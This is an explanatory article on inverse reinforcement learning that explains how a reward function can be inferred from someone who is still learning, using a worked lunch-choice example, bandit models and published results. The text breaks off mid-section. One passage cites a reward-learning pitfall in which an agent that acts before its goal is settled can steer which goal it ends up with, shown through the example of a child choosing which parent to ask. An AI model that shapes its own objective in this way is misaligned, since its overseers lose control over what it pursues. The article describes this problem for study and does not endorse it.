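# Learning a reward function from human behaviour during learning rather than after it

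## What did Russell ask in 1998?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a program, and its reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, published in the proceedings of the 1998 Conference on Computational Learning Theory (COLT). He asked, among other things, whether an observer can determine the reward function while the agent is still learning, or only once the learning is over.

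Most of the methods that followed start from an agent that already knows what it wants and is reasonably good at getting it.

### Reinforcement learning and its inverse

Suppose Ana has just started a job in a town she does not know and has to find lunch every working day. There is a noodle bar and a bakery near the office. Her reward function gives each lunch a number, which might depend on taste, price and the length of the queue. Her policy is her rule for choosing, such as noodles when it rains and the bakery otherwise. A policy can also use probabilities, for example an 80% chance of noodles when it rains.

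In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy so as to collect more reward over time. The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

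R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where s and a stand for the state and the action at each step. With γ = 0.9, tomorrow's lunch counts for 0.9 of today's and the one after that for 0.81. The value of an action is therefore more than its immediate reward. An expensive lunch on Monday leaves Ana with less money on Friday, and a sensible policy takes that into account.

IRL reverses the reinforcement learning problem. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as finding the reward function that best explains an observed record of states and actions, given the rest of the decision process. In Ana's case, the observer sees which door she walks through but not whether she enjoyed the meal.

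Arora and Doshi report Russell's reason for inferring Ana's reward function rather than simply copying what she does, which is that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. If the noodle bar closes, the rule "go to the noodle bar" is useless, but a machine that knows Ana likes her lunch hot, quick and cheap can still rank the remaining options. Designers also find it hard to write a good reward function by hand, and they can use a demonstration instead. Arora and Doshi describe an early and well-known application in which researchers recorded an expert, who had long since finished learning, flying a remote-controlled helicopter. The researchers inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight and used the result to train a controller for advanced manoeuvres.

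### The noisily optimal chooser

To infer reward from behaviour, an observer needs an assumption about how the two are connected. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, list the three that most IRL algorithms use: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. All three, they write, amount to assuming that the agent is noisily optimal. Such an agent picks the best action most often, and its errors are random and unrelated to experience. Its policy is also typically stationary, meaning it does not change over time.

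Noisy optimality comes in two common forms. One is the exponential rule behind Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) = exp(value of the action / τ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all actions

The number τ is the temperature. Suppose a lunch that Ana enjoys is worth 1 and one that she does not enjoy is worth 0. If she enjoys the noodle bar seven times in ten and the bakery five times in ten, their values are 0.7 and 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, she chooses the noodle bar 88% of the time. At a temperature of 1, she chooses it 55% of the time, barely more often than if she tossed a coin. At 0.02, she chooses the bakery about once in 22,000 lunches. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that an agent follows exactly this kind of rule if it maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, with the temperature as the weight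 on the bonus.

In the other, cruder form, the agent takes the best option with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one at random. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) uses this as its model of a person who knows what she wants. With ε = 0.1 and two places to eat, Ana goes to the noodle bar 95% of the time, because half of her random picks are also the noodle bar.

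The choice between these rules affects what an observer can learn. Under the exponential rule, Ana picks a slightly worse option more often than a much worse one, so an observer can infer the size of the gap from how often she picks each. If the observer knows that τ is 0.1 and sees her choose noodles 88% of the time, they can calculate a gap of 0.2. Under the ε rule, Ana would split her lunches 95 to 5 whether the gap were 0.2 or 0.002, so the observer learns only which place is better. Neither rule accounts for experience, so Ana's probabilities are the same on her first day in town as on her thousandth.

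### Why behaviour does not fix a single reward

Even an observer with a correct model of the agent and unlimited data cannot recover the reward function exactly. Cao and colleagues credit Russell's 1998 abstract with this observation, but Arora and Doshi credit the paper on IRL that Russell wrote with Andrew Ng two years later.

If Ana is perfectly rational and always eats noodles, then every reward function that ranks noodles at least as high as bread fits her behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. First, a function that gives everything the same reward makes any behaviour optimal. Second, rescaling a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. Third, two reward functions that differ in substance may both make the observed behaviour optimal.

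Noise helps only partly. The exponential rule depends on differences between values, so adding 100 to the value of every lunch changes nothing. The rule also divides values by the temperature, so values of 0.7 and 0.5 at a temperature of 0.1 produce the same choices as values of 7 and 5 at a temperature of 1. An observer who does not know the temperature therefore cannot tell whether Ana has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully.

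With choices that have consequences later on, the ambiguity gets worse. Cao and colleagues prove that for any observed policy π with positive probabilities, and for any function v at all that gives a number to each state, there is exactly one reward function that makes π the optimal noisy policy and v the long-run value of each state:

R(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected v of the next state)

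So the observer can pick v freely and always find a reward to match. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. If Ana's lunches involve 10 situations and 4 places to eat, her reward function has 40 numbers. In each situation the observer learns 4 probabilities, but they must add up to one, so only 3 are independent. That makes 30 facts for 40 unknowns, and the 10 left over are the 10 values of v. The observer cannot tell whether Ana eats cheaply on Monday because she likes the bakery or because she is saving for Friday.

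The difference between valuing Ana's lunches at 0.7 and at 100.7 is harmless if the ranking is the same, but we do need to know whether she likes the bakery or is saving for Friday, because the two explanations predict different behaviour once prices change. Cao and colleagues connect this with Robert Lucas's famous criticism in economics that decision rules shift when circumstances do, so a pattern fitted to old behaviour may fail in the new circumstances where someone wants to use it. They also show that an observer who knows the temperature can recover the reward up to a constant by seeing behaviour from the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another solution, from Ng and Russell, which gets a single answer by convention rather than from evidence,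 by choosing the candidate reward function under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a margin.

### Learning in its simplest form

The standard minimal model of a learner is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. The player chooses repeatedly among options, called arms. Each arm has a fixed average reward, which the player can discover only by trying it. Ana's problem is a bandit with two arms if the weather and her budget don't matter. The noodle bar has an average reward of 0.7 and the bakery 0.5, but she knows neither number on her first day.

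The usual score is regret, the reward lost, summed over rounds, by not always choosing the best arm. In the notation of Chan and colleagues,

regret after T rounds = Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) × (number of times the player chose arm k)

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μₖ that of arm k. Each bakery lunch costs Ana 0.2. If she eats there on 30 of her first 100 days, her regret is 6, or six enjoyable lunches that she could have expected and did not get.

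A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round falls to zero in the long run, even if the mistakes never stop. Suppose Ana eats noodles every day except days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when she goes to the bakery. After 100 days she has been there 10 times and her regret is 2, an average of 0.02 a day. After 10,000 days she has been there 100 times and her regret has grown to 20, but the average has dropped to 0.002 and is still falling towards zero, so the strategy is consistent. Someone who knows from the start that the noodle bar is better, but follows the ε rule with ε = 0.1, eats at the bakery on 5% of days, and their average regret stays at 0.01 a day. After 100 days that person's total regret is about 1, against Ana's 2, but after 10,000 days it is about 100, against her 20.

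Chan and colleagues cite the classical result that, for any strategy, there are bandits on which expected regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Anyone who watches a competent learner will therefore see her choose inferior options, and she may have good reason to.

### The question about timing

Russell's interest in the inverse problem came partly from the study of living things. According to Arora and Doshi, he suggested that IRL could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. Cao and colleagues trace the inverse problem back to control theory, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether the costs that an optimal controller minimises can be inferred from its behaviour. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s to determine people's utility functions from their choices, and Thomas Sargent's 1978 study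 of labour demand extended the approach to decisions that unfold over time.

In 2000 Ng and Russell turned the idea into algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defines the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". One of the paper's two motives was to use reinforcement learning as a model of "human and animal learning", as quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*; the other was to build agents that behave successfully in a given domain. The definition is in some tension with the first motive because it excludes the behaviour of people and animals that are still learning. Chan and colleagues call the name "inverse reinforcement learning" something of a misnomer, because the standard assumptions invert optimal behaviour rather than learning.

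Russell's question about timing concerns that gap. An observer who starts on Ana's first day sees her switch between noodles and bread for a month or two before she forms anything like a settled habit. Can the observer work out what she likes from the switching itself?

There are reasons to infer an agent's reward function while it is still learning. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, point out that an agent among other agents often cannot wait for them to become experts before deciding whether to cooperate or compete. They add that learners may show more than experts do. A driver learning a new racing circuit gets into many different situations, including dangerous ones that an expert rarely encounters, and an observer can learn from her reactions which ones to avoid. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning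 the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film recommender whose user is still trying out genres and has not yet discovered that she likes thrillers best.

Twenty-two years after Russell asked the question, Ramponi and colleagues still called the problem "quite new" and knew of only one earlier paper that studied it. Russell co-wrote the 2026 paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which treats the problem formally. That paper and the one by Chan and colleagues both cite his 1998 abstract as a source for IRL in general. They share a subject with his question about timing, but neither is presented as a reply to it.

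"During learning" can also refer to either the person's learning or the observer's. In Russell's question, the person is still learning, and the observer could record three months of Ana's lunches and compute a single answer at the end. A separate difficulty arises when a robot, meaning any system that acts on a person's behalf, has to act before it has finished its own inference. For example, an app on its third day of service might have to order lunch for a man who has eaten in the same town for twenty years and knows exactly what he likes. The app still has nearly everything to learn about his tastes. Assistance games, in which a robot and a person share a reward that only the person knows, have this structure.

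Acting before the inference is finished creates other problems. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives the example of a child who is deciding between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and who will adopt the career recommended by whichever parent they ask. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and yields a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor's. A child who could predict both parents' answers could choose their own goal by choosing whom to ask. This problem comes entirely from acting before the goal is settled, not from misreading an expert's preferences.

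Both difficulties occur together in the assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues, where a person who is still learning suggests an arm and a robot that sees no rewards decides which arm to pull. Solving one does not necessarily solve the other. An app that handles its own uncertainty well with the twenty-year regular will still treat Ana's first visits to the bakery as signs of a settled taste if its model of her doesn't allow for learning.

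## Why is a person who is still learning harder to read?

Suppose an observer has a record of where Ana ate on her first ten working days in town. She ate at the bakery on the first six days and at the noodle bar on the last four. The observer assumes that she is noisily optimal with ε = 0.1, so on any day she picks the better place with probability 0.95 and the worse one with probability 0.05. The probability of this record is then 0.95⁶ × 0.05⁴ if the bakery is better and 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁴ if the noodle bar is better. The ratio is (0.95/0.05)² = 19² = 361, so an observer who started at even odds now gives odds of 361 to 1 that Ana likes the bakery better.

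In fact she enjoys seven noodle lunches in ten and only five bakery lunches in ten. The observer calculated correctly from a wrong assumption about Ana. A noisily optimal bakery-lover would make four or more mistakes in ten lunches only about once in a thousand times, which is a sign that the assumption is wrong. An observer who only compares the two places will miss this sign, because a noodle-lover would have had to make six mistakes, which is even less likely.

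Ana's behaviour differs from a finished learner's in four ways.

### Her choices depend on rewards that the observer cannot see

A person who knows her tastes can choose without thinking about last Tuesday, but a learner can't. Chan and colleagues define the inverse bandit, the problem of inferring the arms' rewards from a learner's choices alone, with a learner whose strategy takes in all her past choices and all her past rewards. The observer sees only the choices. To work out how likely a record is under some guess about Ana's tastes, the observer has to add up every history of good and bad lunches that could have produced it:

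P(choices | tastes) = Σ over reward histories of Πₜ P(choice t | earlier choices and rewards) × P(reward t | tastes)

The choices of a person who is still learning depend on what they have experienced so far. If each lunch is either good or bad, ten lunches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible histories. Ana might walk to the bakery on Thursday because Wednesday's sandwich was excellent or because Tuesday's noodles were cold, and each explanation implies something different about what she likes.

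### Her policy changes

Under noisy optimality, every lunch is an independent draw from the same probabilities, so six bakery lunches and four noodle lunches give odds of 361 to 1 in any order. Chan and colleagues point out that a learner's choices are not independent and identically distributed. Her probabilities change as she learns, so a total over three months mixes her guesses in the first week with her opinions in the twelfth. Her choices also depend on one another. One bad bowl of noodles can send her to the bakery for a fortnight, and an observer who treats those ten lunches as independent evidence counts the same bad bowl ten times.

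### Exploration looks like liking

A learner sometimes picks an option to find out about it. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, models a person who learns how much he likes something by consuming it, so he must weigh enjoyment now against information that will improve his later choices. An observer can't tell from the choice alone whether he made it for enjoyment or for information. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps rearranging her desk to see what works. A robot that takes each arrangement as a sign of what she likes will infer the wrong preferences.

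Bids can be misread in the same way. In *Preference Learning in Consecutive Experimental Auctions*, Shogren, List and Hayes (2000) tested two explanations for the strikingly high bids people had made for new food products in laboratory auctions. The bidders might have been excited by the experiment, or they might have been paying to find out whether they liked the food. Participants bid in four consecutive auctions for candy bars, mangoes and irradiated meat, which differ in how familiar they are. The results pointed to the second explanation. A high bid for irradiated meat may therefore be partly a payment for information, and an observer who treats it as a measure of liking alone will overestimate how much the bidder likes the meat.

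### Early bad luck can last

Suppose Ana already knows that she enjoys half of her bakery lunches. She starts with the noodle bar and stays for as long as her average there is at least as good. She leaves once bad noodle lunches outnumber good ones, and she never comes back, because she gets no new evidence about noodles at the bakery. Let x be the probability that this ever happens. Either her first noodle lunch is bad (probability 0.3), or it is good (probability 0.7) and the bad ones later have to make up two steps instead of one, which happens with probability x². So

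x = 0.3 + 0.7x²

and the solution that applies is x = 3/7. In about 43% of cases Ana settles at the worse place for good.

Chan and colleagues describe a learner's errors as "stateful and self-reinforcing", whereas a noisily optimal person who wanders into the wrong place today is no more likely to do so tomorrow. A learner's errors are also hard to spot, because a stuck learner looks like a person with firm tastes. After one bad bowl of noodles and twenty bakery lunches, the observer using the ε rule would give odds of 19¹⁹ to 1, a number with 25 digits, that the person prefers the bakery. More bakery lunches would only make the observer more confident.

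### What a switch can reveal

Expert behaviour can be hard to interpret too. If an expert chooses the same option every time, many reward functions could explain that choice, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues also note. A learner who changes her mind gives the observer more information, if the observer knows why she changes it.

Suppose Ana plays win-stay-lose-shift, meaning she returns to a place after a good lunch and switches after a bad one. With two places to eat, Chan and colleagues' version of this rule has no randomness, so each choice reveals how the previous lunch went. An observer who knows the rule can fill in nearly all of the missing rewards in the ten-lunch record.

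| Lunch | Place | What Ana did next | How the lunch was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Bakery | Went back each time | Good, five times |
| 6 | Bakery | Switched | Bad |
| 7 to 9 | Noodle bar | Went back each time | Good, three times |
| 10 | Noodle bar | Not yet seen | Unknown |

The bakery has five wins and one loss, and the noodle bar has three wins and no losses. Before seeing any outcomes, the observer treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each place. After w wins and l losses, the distribution for the success rate is Beta(w + 1, l + 1), with mean (w + 1)/(w + l + 2). The bakery's distribution is therefore Beta(6, 2), with mean 0.75, and the noodle bar's is Beta(4, 1), with mean 0.80.

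To compare the two places, take some value p for the bakery's success rate. Under Beta(4, 1) the noodle bar's rate falls below p with probability p⁴. The probability that the noodle bar is better is therefore 1 minus the average of p⁴ over the bakery's distribution:

1 − (6 × 7 × 8 × 9)/(8 × 9 × 10 × 11) = 1 − 42/110 ≈ 0.62

The same ten lunches that gave odds of 361 to 1 for the bakery now slightly favour the noodle bar. The order matters too. If Ana had eaten four noodle lunches first and then six at the bakery, the same method would give the bakery a probability of 0.82, while the observer with the ε rule would still give it odds of 361 to 1.

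The observer who arrived at 0.62 already knew Ana's learning rule, which is a lot to assume. If Ana had decided in advance to try the bakery for six days and the noodle bar for four, the observer could learn nothing from her switch, and the correct answer would be 50:50. An observer who assumed win-stay-lose-shift would still calculate 0.62 and could not detect the mistake from these ten lunches.

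*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which a learner reveals a preference that an expert would not. A machine has two buttons, one for an apple and one for a banana, but with some probability it swaps the fruit. An observer can see which button the person presses and which fruit comes out, and wants to know which fruit she prefers. If the swap probability is 0.5, both buttons give the same chance of each fruit. An expert knows this and has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she likes. A learner who has just received an apple leans towards the same button if she likes apples and towards the other if she doesn't. This reveals her preference, even though it doesn't improve her chances of getting the fruit she wants. When the machine rarely swaps the fruit, the expert's choices reveal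 more than the learner's.

Giles and Chan also tested what happens when the observer misjudges whether a demonstrator is still learning. They simulated learners moving around a five-by-five grid, with 25 possible reward functions, so a blind guess has a 4% chance of being right. An observer who assumed the learner had a fixed, noisily optimal policy gave the true reward function a probability of barely more than 4% after 181 demonstrations. Mistaking a finished learner for a novice was about as bad. When the observer ignored learning, the earliest demonstrations misled it most, and Giles and Chan take this as a justification for the common practice of letting demonstrators rehearse before data collection. All the learners in these experiments were programs whose learning rules the researchers had chosen, not people.

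### Do people find out what they like by trying it?

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) recounts the economist Charles Plott's 1996 proposal that people discover their preferences through reflection and practice, as Ana is doing, and that their choices become consistent in the process.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, ran an experiment based on this idea. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 646 completed the study. Each participant had 10 or 20 rounds in which to spend a small budget on bread and ten fictional fruits. Bread was always available and worth 65 points. Each fruit had a true value between 50 and 80 points, which stayed fixed for that participant. Participants started with only a rough guess of each fruit's value, which could be off by up to 25 points, or 49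 in some groups, and buying one unit revealed the true value. The rarer fruits were available in a quarter of the rounds and the others in half. At the end, participants exchanged their points for money and earned about $4.80 on average.

Only 15.9% of participants with 10 rounds tried every fruit, compared with 50.2% of those with 20. Trying a new fruit meant giving up one that already looked good, and most people eventually stopped. Of those with 20 rounds, 86% tried nothing new in the last three, so at least a third of that group ended on familiar fruits even though they had not tried them all. People also chose one fruit over another in one round and reversed that choice later. These reversals became rarer from the sixth round on.

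The participants also became too pessimistic. Their guesses were right on average in the first round, but by the end they undervalued the goods by about 2.9 points in the short version and 2.0 in the long one. Participants who overvalued a fruit bought it and found out, but those who undervalued one often left it alone and kept their mistake, as Ana does after one bad bowl of noodles.

A person's behaviour can settle down before she has found out what she likes, which is a problem for an observer. Delaney and colleagues argue that researchers are wrong to read stable choices as evidence that people know their tastes. Their later theoretical paper, *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025), concludes that choices eventually stabilise but may not match the person's true preferences when they do.

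The experiment also shows that learning doesn't explain every odd choice. In 21% of all choices, people took a good they had already tried when another one with a higher known value was available. These were errors, mostly small ones, and a researcher using a model of learning without noise would misinterpret them.

The researchers assigned people's tastes for the fictional fruit, and the software reported a fruit's value after a single purchase. The experiment therefore shows how people explore when they have fixed tastes to discover, but it can't show that real tastes are fixed or that trying something once is enough to reveal them.

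In a cruder, real-world test, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied London commuters before and after an Underground strike that forced many of them onto new routes. Some kept their new route afterwards (about 5% of those forced to change, according to The Spectator's *The Wiki Man*), which suggests that their old one had not been their best option. They may have learned about the trains rather than about their own preferences, but either way, an observer who took their routes before the strike as a settled preference would have been misled.

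More experience doesn't always teach people what they like. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that what people learn depends on which goods they encounter together, and that shops, playlists and recommendation feeds often determine this. If Ana goes to the noodle bar only with a colleague who makes her laugh, even after a hundred lunches she won't know whether she likes the noodles or the company. An observer who knows exactly how she learns won't be able to tell either.

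### Learning a taste or acquiring one

So far Ana's tastes have stayed the same and only her estimates of them have changed, but tastes can change too. *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)* (Chapman and Gneezy, 2024) illustrates the difference with sushi and coffee. Someone who tries sushi and loves it has discovered a preference she already had, while someone who learns to enjoy coffee after weeks of disliking it has acquired a new one. The paper's third category is habit, where a person keeps doing something after the incentive for it has gone, and her preferences needn't have changed.

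The ten lunches fit a change of taste very well. Suppose Ana knew what she liked all along, and her favourite changed from the bakery to the noodle bar after the sixth lunch. With ε = 0.1, the record is 19⁴ (about 130,000) times more likely if her taste changed this way than if she always preferred the bakery and made four mistakes. An observer who chose this explanation after seeing the data should discount that figure, but dividing it by the nine possible switching days still leaves more than 14,000. This observer would conclude that Ana now clearly prefers noodles, whereas the one who assumed win-stay-lose-shift was only 62% sure. The two would also disagree about the first six lunches, which are out of date if her taste changed but are still evidence that the bakery is quite good if she was learning.

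Extra information can sometimes show whether a person's behaviour changed because they learned something or because their tastes changed. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* used supermarket scanner data and found that shoppers' preferences for meat and vegetables in spring differed notably from those in autumn and winter. If this pattern came back every spring, it would be hard to explain as discovery, since shoppers would already know what they liked from previous years. The speed of a change may also help. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2024), in *How Do Habits Form?*, found that completing one health screening raised later attendance by 32 to 36 percentage points, while a second screening had no detectable further effect. A change that follows one experience and doesn't grow with the next looks more like finding something out than like a taste growing with practice, though an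 observer with only the attendance records could not be sure.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can change with experience and time, but each arm in their bandit has a fixed average reward. Their model therefore doesn't cover the coffee drinker or a robot whose help changes what the person wants.

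## Can a reward be recovered by only watching someone learn?

In the inverse bandit, the observer sees a learner's choices but none of the rewards. Chan and colleagues tested how much knowing the learner's rule helps the observer. They simulated learners choosing among four arms, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0, with a success rate drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each arm. The observer saw five choices and computed a probability distribution over the four success rates, once using the learner's actual rule and once assuming the learner was noisily optimal.

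The score was the logarithm of the probability density that the observer gave to the true success rates. This density is higher when the observer puts more probability near those rates. Before seeing any choices, the observer treats all combinations of success rates as equally likely, so the density is 1 everywhere and the score is log 1 = 0. A positive score therefore means the choices moved the observer towards the truth, while a negative score means the observer would have done better to ignore them.

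Suppose there is only one place to eat, with a true success rate of 0.7. One good lunch raises the observer's density at 0.7 from 1 to 1.4, and one bad lunch lowers it from 1 to 0.6. A bad lunch can mislead even an observer with the correct model, but an observer's average score over all the success rates it considers possible can be negative only if its model is wrong.

| Learner's actual rule | Observer knows the rule | Observer assumes noisy optimality |
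|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy: the arm with the best average so far, with occasional random picks | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling: each arm as often as the learner thinks it might be the best | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper-credible limit: a bonus for uncertain arms, plus random noise | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index: the optimal rule for a bandit with discounting | 0.94 | 0.20 |
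| Noisily optimal (knows the best arm from the start) | – | 1.55 |

For three of the five learners, the observer that ignored learning ended with a worse estimate of the reward than it started with. Knowing the learner's rule raised the score in every case, but only to just above zero for Thompson sampling and the upper-credible limit.

The noisily optimal chooser scored 1.55, higher than any learner, so rewards are easier to infer from five choices when the person already knows what she wants. But if an expert always eats noodles, her choices don't show how much worse she finds the bakery.

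### When a learner gives up on an option

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, looked for the missing information in the period before the learner settles on an option. They quote Russell's question of whether an observer can determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning", and prove that this is possible for some learning rules. They reason that a careful learner drops a bad option quickly and a nearly good one slowly, so the time when she drops an option shows how much worse it is than the best one.

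The simplest case is a rule called successive arm elimination. The learner tries all the remaining options in turn and keeps an average for each one, with a margin of error that shrinks as the visits add up. In the version that explores least, the margin after n visits to each option is

C = √(2 log T / n)

where T is the total number of rounds. The learner drops an option once its average is at least 2C below the best one. The observer can't see the averages, but it can see the last visit to the dropped option, and it knows that the difference between the averages had just reached about 2C. It therefore takes 2C as its estimate of the gap.

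Suppose Ana follows this rule over 20,000 lunches and drops the bakery after 2,000 visits. Then C = √(2 × 9.90 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0995, and the estimated gap is 0.199, close to the true gap of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If she had dropped the bakery after only 500 visits, the estimate would have been 0.398.

Guo and colleagues also consider the upper-confidence-bound rule, which never drops an option completely. The learner always picks the option with the highest sum of average and margin, and an option she has rarely tried has a wide margin, so she may pick it even if its average is lower. When she switches from the bakery back to the noodle bar, the two sums must be nearly equal, so the gap between the averages is close to the difference between the margins. If at the last such switch Ana has been to the bakery 370 times and to the noodle bar 19,600 times, the margins are 0.231 and 0.032, and the observer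 again gets a gap of about 0.2.

For both rules, Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error in an option's estimated reward is at most

constant × √(log(n√K) / n)

where n is now the expected number of times the learner tries that option and K is the number of options. They also prove a limit that applies to every method and every learning rule. For any bandit whose average rewards lie between ¼ and ¾, there is another one such that the expected error on at least one of the two is 1/(16√n) or more. The reason is that even an observer who saw all the rewards would have only n of them to average. Apart from the constant and the logarithm, then, an observer who sees only which door Ana walks through can do as well as one who reads her diary.

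The same results show that rewards are harder to estimate from watching a better learner. With two options, the estimation error is roughly proportional to 1/√regret, so halving the error takes about four times as much regret. Guo and colleagues' simulations with two options and 100 runs agreed with this: the slope of squared error against regret on logarithmic scales was very close to −1. With four options, the worst ones were the hardest to estimate because the learner abandoned them first.

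For this to work, the observer has to know the rule and the formula for the margins. If it doesn't know the constants in that formula, it can still recover the gaps up to a common scale, so it can tell that one option is twice as far behind the best as another. To recover the rewards themselves and not just the gaps, it also has to know the average reward of the best option, because adding the same amount to every reward wouldn't change what the learner does.

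An observer can't always recover the rewards by watching a good learner. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who picks at random for about T^(2/3) of T rounds and then commits to whichever option has done best. This learner is consistent, but the random choices don't depend on the rewards, and the final choice shows only which option came out ahead. Estimating rewards from how often each option is tried doesn't work in general either. Many good learners try an inferior option roughly log T/gap² times, where the gap is the difference in average reward between that option and the best one. But the constant factor differs between options, so an estimate based on this formula alone doesn't converge to the correct value.

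Win-stay-lose-shift is the reverse case. Ana would leave the bakery after 50% of her lunches there and the noodle bar after 30%, so an observer who knows the rule can work out both success rates from how often she leaves, without knowing either in advance. But she would keep eating at the bakery 37.5% of the time.

The theorem also needs very long records. For two places with a gap of 0.2, it applies only after about 15,400 lunches, or 62 years at 250 working days a year. Under successive elimination, Ana would alternate between the two places for the first 16 years. Records of this length are reasonable for software, and Guo and colleagues' main application is a program that searches for the best way to charge a battery. They treated each charging protocol as an arm and the expected battery lifetime as its reward, and simulated the search with lifetimes fitted to experimental data and physical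 models. With 20 protocols, their estimates of the lifetimes improved as the record grew. An observer could therefore learn how good the rejected protocols were without repeating the experiments. Guo and colleagues leave learners who randomise their choices, as people do, for future work.

### Choices that depend on the situation

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice that affects the rewards. Ana might like noodles only when it rains. An observer who sees the weather and her choices still has to allow for every history of good and bad lunches that could have led to those choices.

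*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) handles this by sampling histories instead of listing them. The observer starts with a guess about the true rewards and the learner's initial beliefs. It then fills in rewards that she could plausibly have received and works out how her beliefs would have changed in response. For each day, it draws two possible versions of her beliefs and favours the one that better predicts what she chose. After many rounds, it adjusts its original guess to make the whole reconstruction more probable, and starts again. This produces an estimate of the rewards and a day-by-day account of the learner's beliefs. The observer must know how she updates her beliefs and how she turns them into choices, but it doesn't have to know her initial beliefs.

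*IBCB* (2024) covers learners who revise their policy only after a batch of choices. It turns the inference into a quadratic programme, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, and handles both deterministic and randomised learners. In one set of tests, it scored about 0.84 on log fitness, where the reference algorithm scored 1. An IRL baseline scored about 0.82, a difference smaller than the variation the paper reports in IBCB's own results.

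### What two successive policies reveal

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit, the learner's choice changes her later options, so the observer also has to separate what she likes now from what she expects later.

Alexis Jacq, Matthieu Geist and colleagues studied this question in *Learning from a Learner* (2019), the only earlier paper on it that Ramponi and colleagues knew of. The paper assumes that the learner makes soft policy improvements. She calculates the long-run value of each action under her current policy, including a bonus for keeping her choices random, then applies the exponential rule to those values to get her new policy.

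Call the old policy π₁, the new one π₂ and the long-run values under the old policy Q₁. The update rule is

π₂(a|s) = exp(Q₁(s, a)/τ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all actions

Taking logarithms gives

Q₁(s, a) = τ log π₂(a|s) + v(s)

where v(s) comes from the sum and is the same for every action in state s. The observer can see π₂ but not v.

The value Q₁(s, a) also equals the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state s′ under the old policy. That value is the average, over the old policy's choices in s′, of Q₁(s′, a′) − τ log π₁(a′|s′). Substituting the expression for Q₁ turns it into v(s′) − τD(s′), where

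D(s′) = Σ π₁(a′|s′) log(π₁(a′|s′) / π₂(a′|s′))

measures how much the learner changed her behaviour in s′. The reward is therefore

R(s, a) = τ log π₂(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected v of the next state) + γτ × (the expected D of the next state)

Apart from the last term, this is the formula Cao and colleagues proved for an agent who has finished learning. When learning ends, π₁ and π₂ are the same, so D is zero and the two formulas agree. The last term corrects for the learner having judged her actions by a policy she was about to improve. Suppose a choice on Monday leads to a situation where Ana used to pick noodles half the time and now picks them 88% of the time. Then D is about 0.43, and with τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 the correction is about 0.04.

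An observer who knows τ, γ and how actions lead from state to state can therefore learn exactly as much from two successive early policies as from the finished expert. Both leave v undetermined. Watching more updates doesn't help, because changing v shifts the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, and this learner responds only to differences between these values.

The assumption that the learner improves steadily is also strong. Ramponi and colleagues object that many learning algorithms don't improve this way, and that people make mistakes while they learn and sometimes get worse.

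### Policy updates as equations

Ramponi and colleagues assume instead that the learner follows the gradient. Her policy depends on a list of adjustable numbers θ, and at each step she changes them in the direction that increases her expected total reward fastest. They also assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If Ana cares only about whether her lunch is hot, quick and cheap, the observer has to find three weights, no matter how many situations and places to eat there are.

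Under these assumptions, each update is a linear equation:

θₜ₊₁ − θₜ = αₜ Mₜ ω

The left-hand side is the change in the policy, αₜ is the step size and ω is the list of reward weights. The matrix Mₜ describes how a small change in each policy number would change the expected discounted total of each feature. It doesn't depend on the weights, so the observer can calculate it without knowing what the learner wants.

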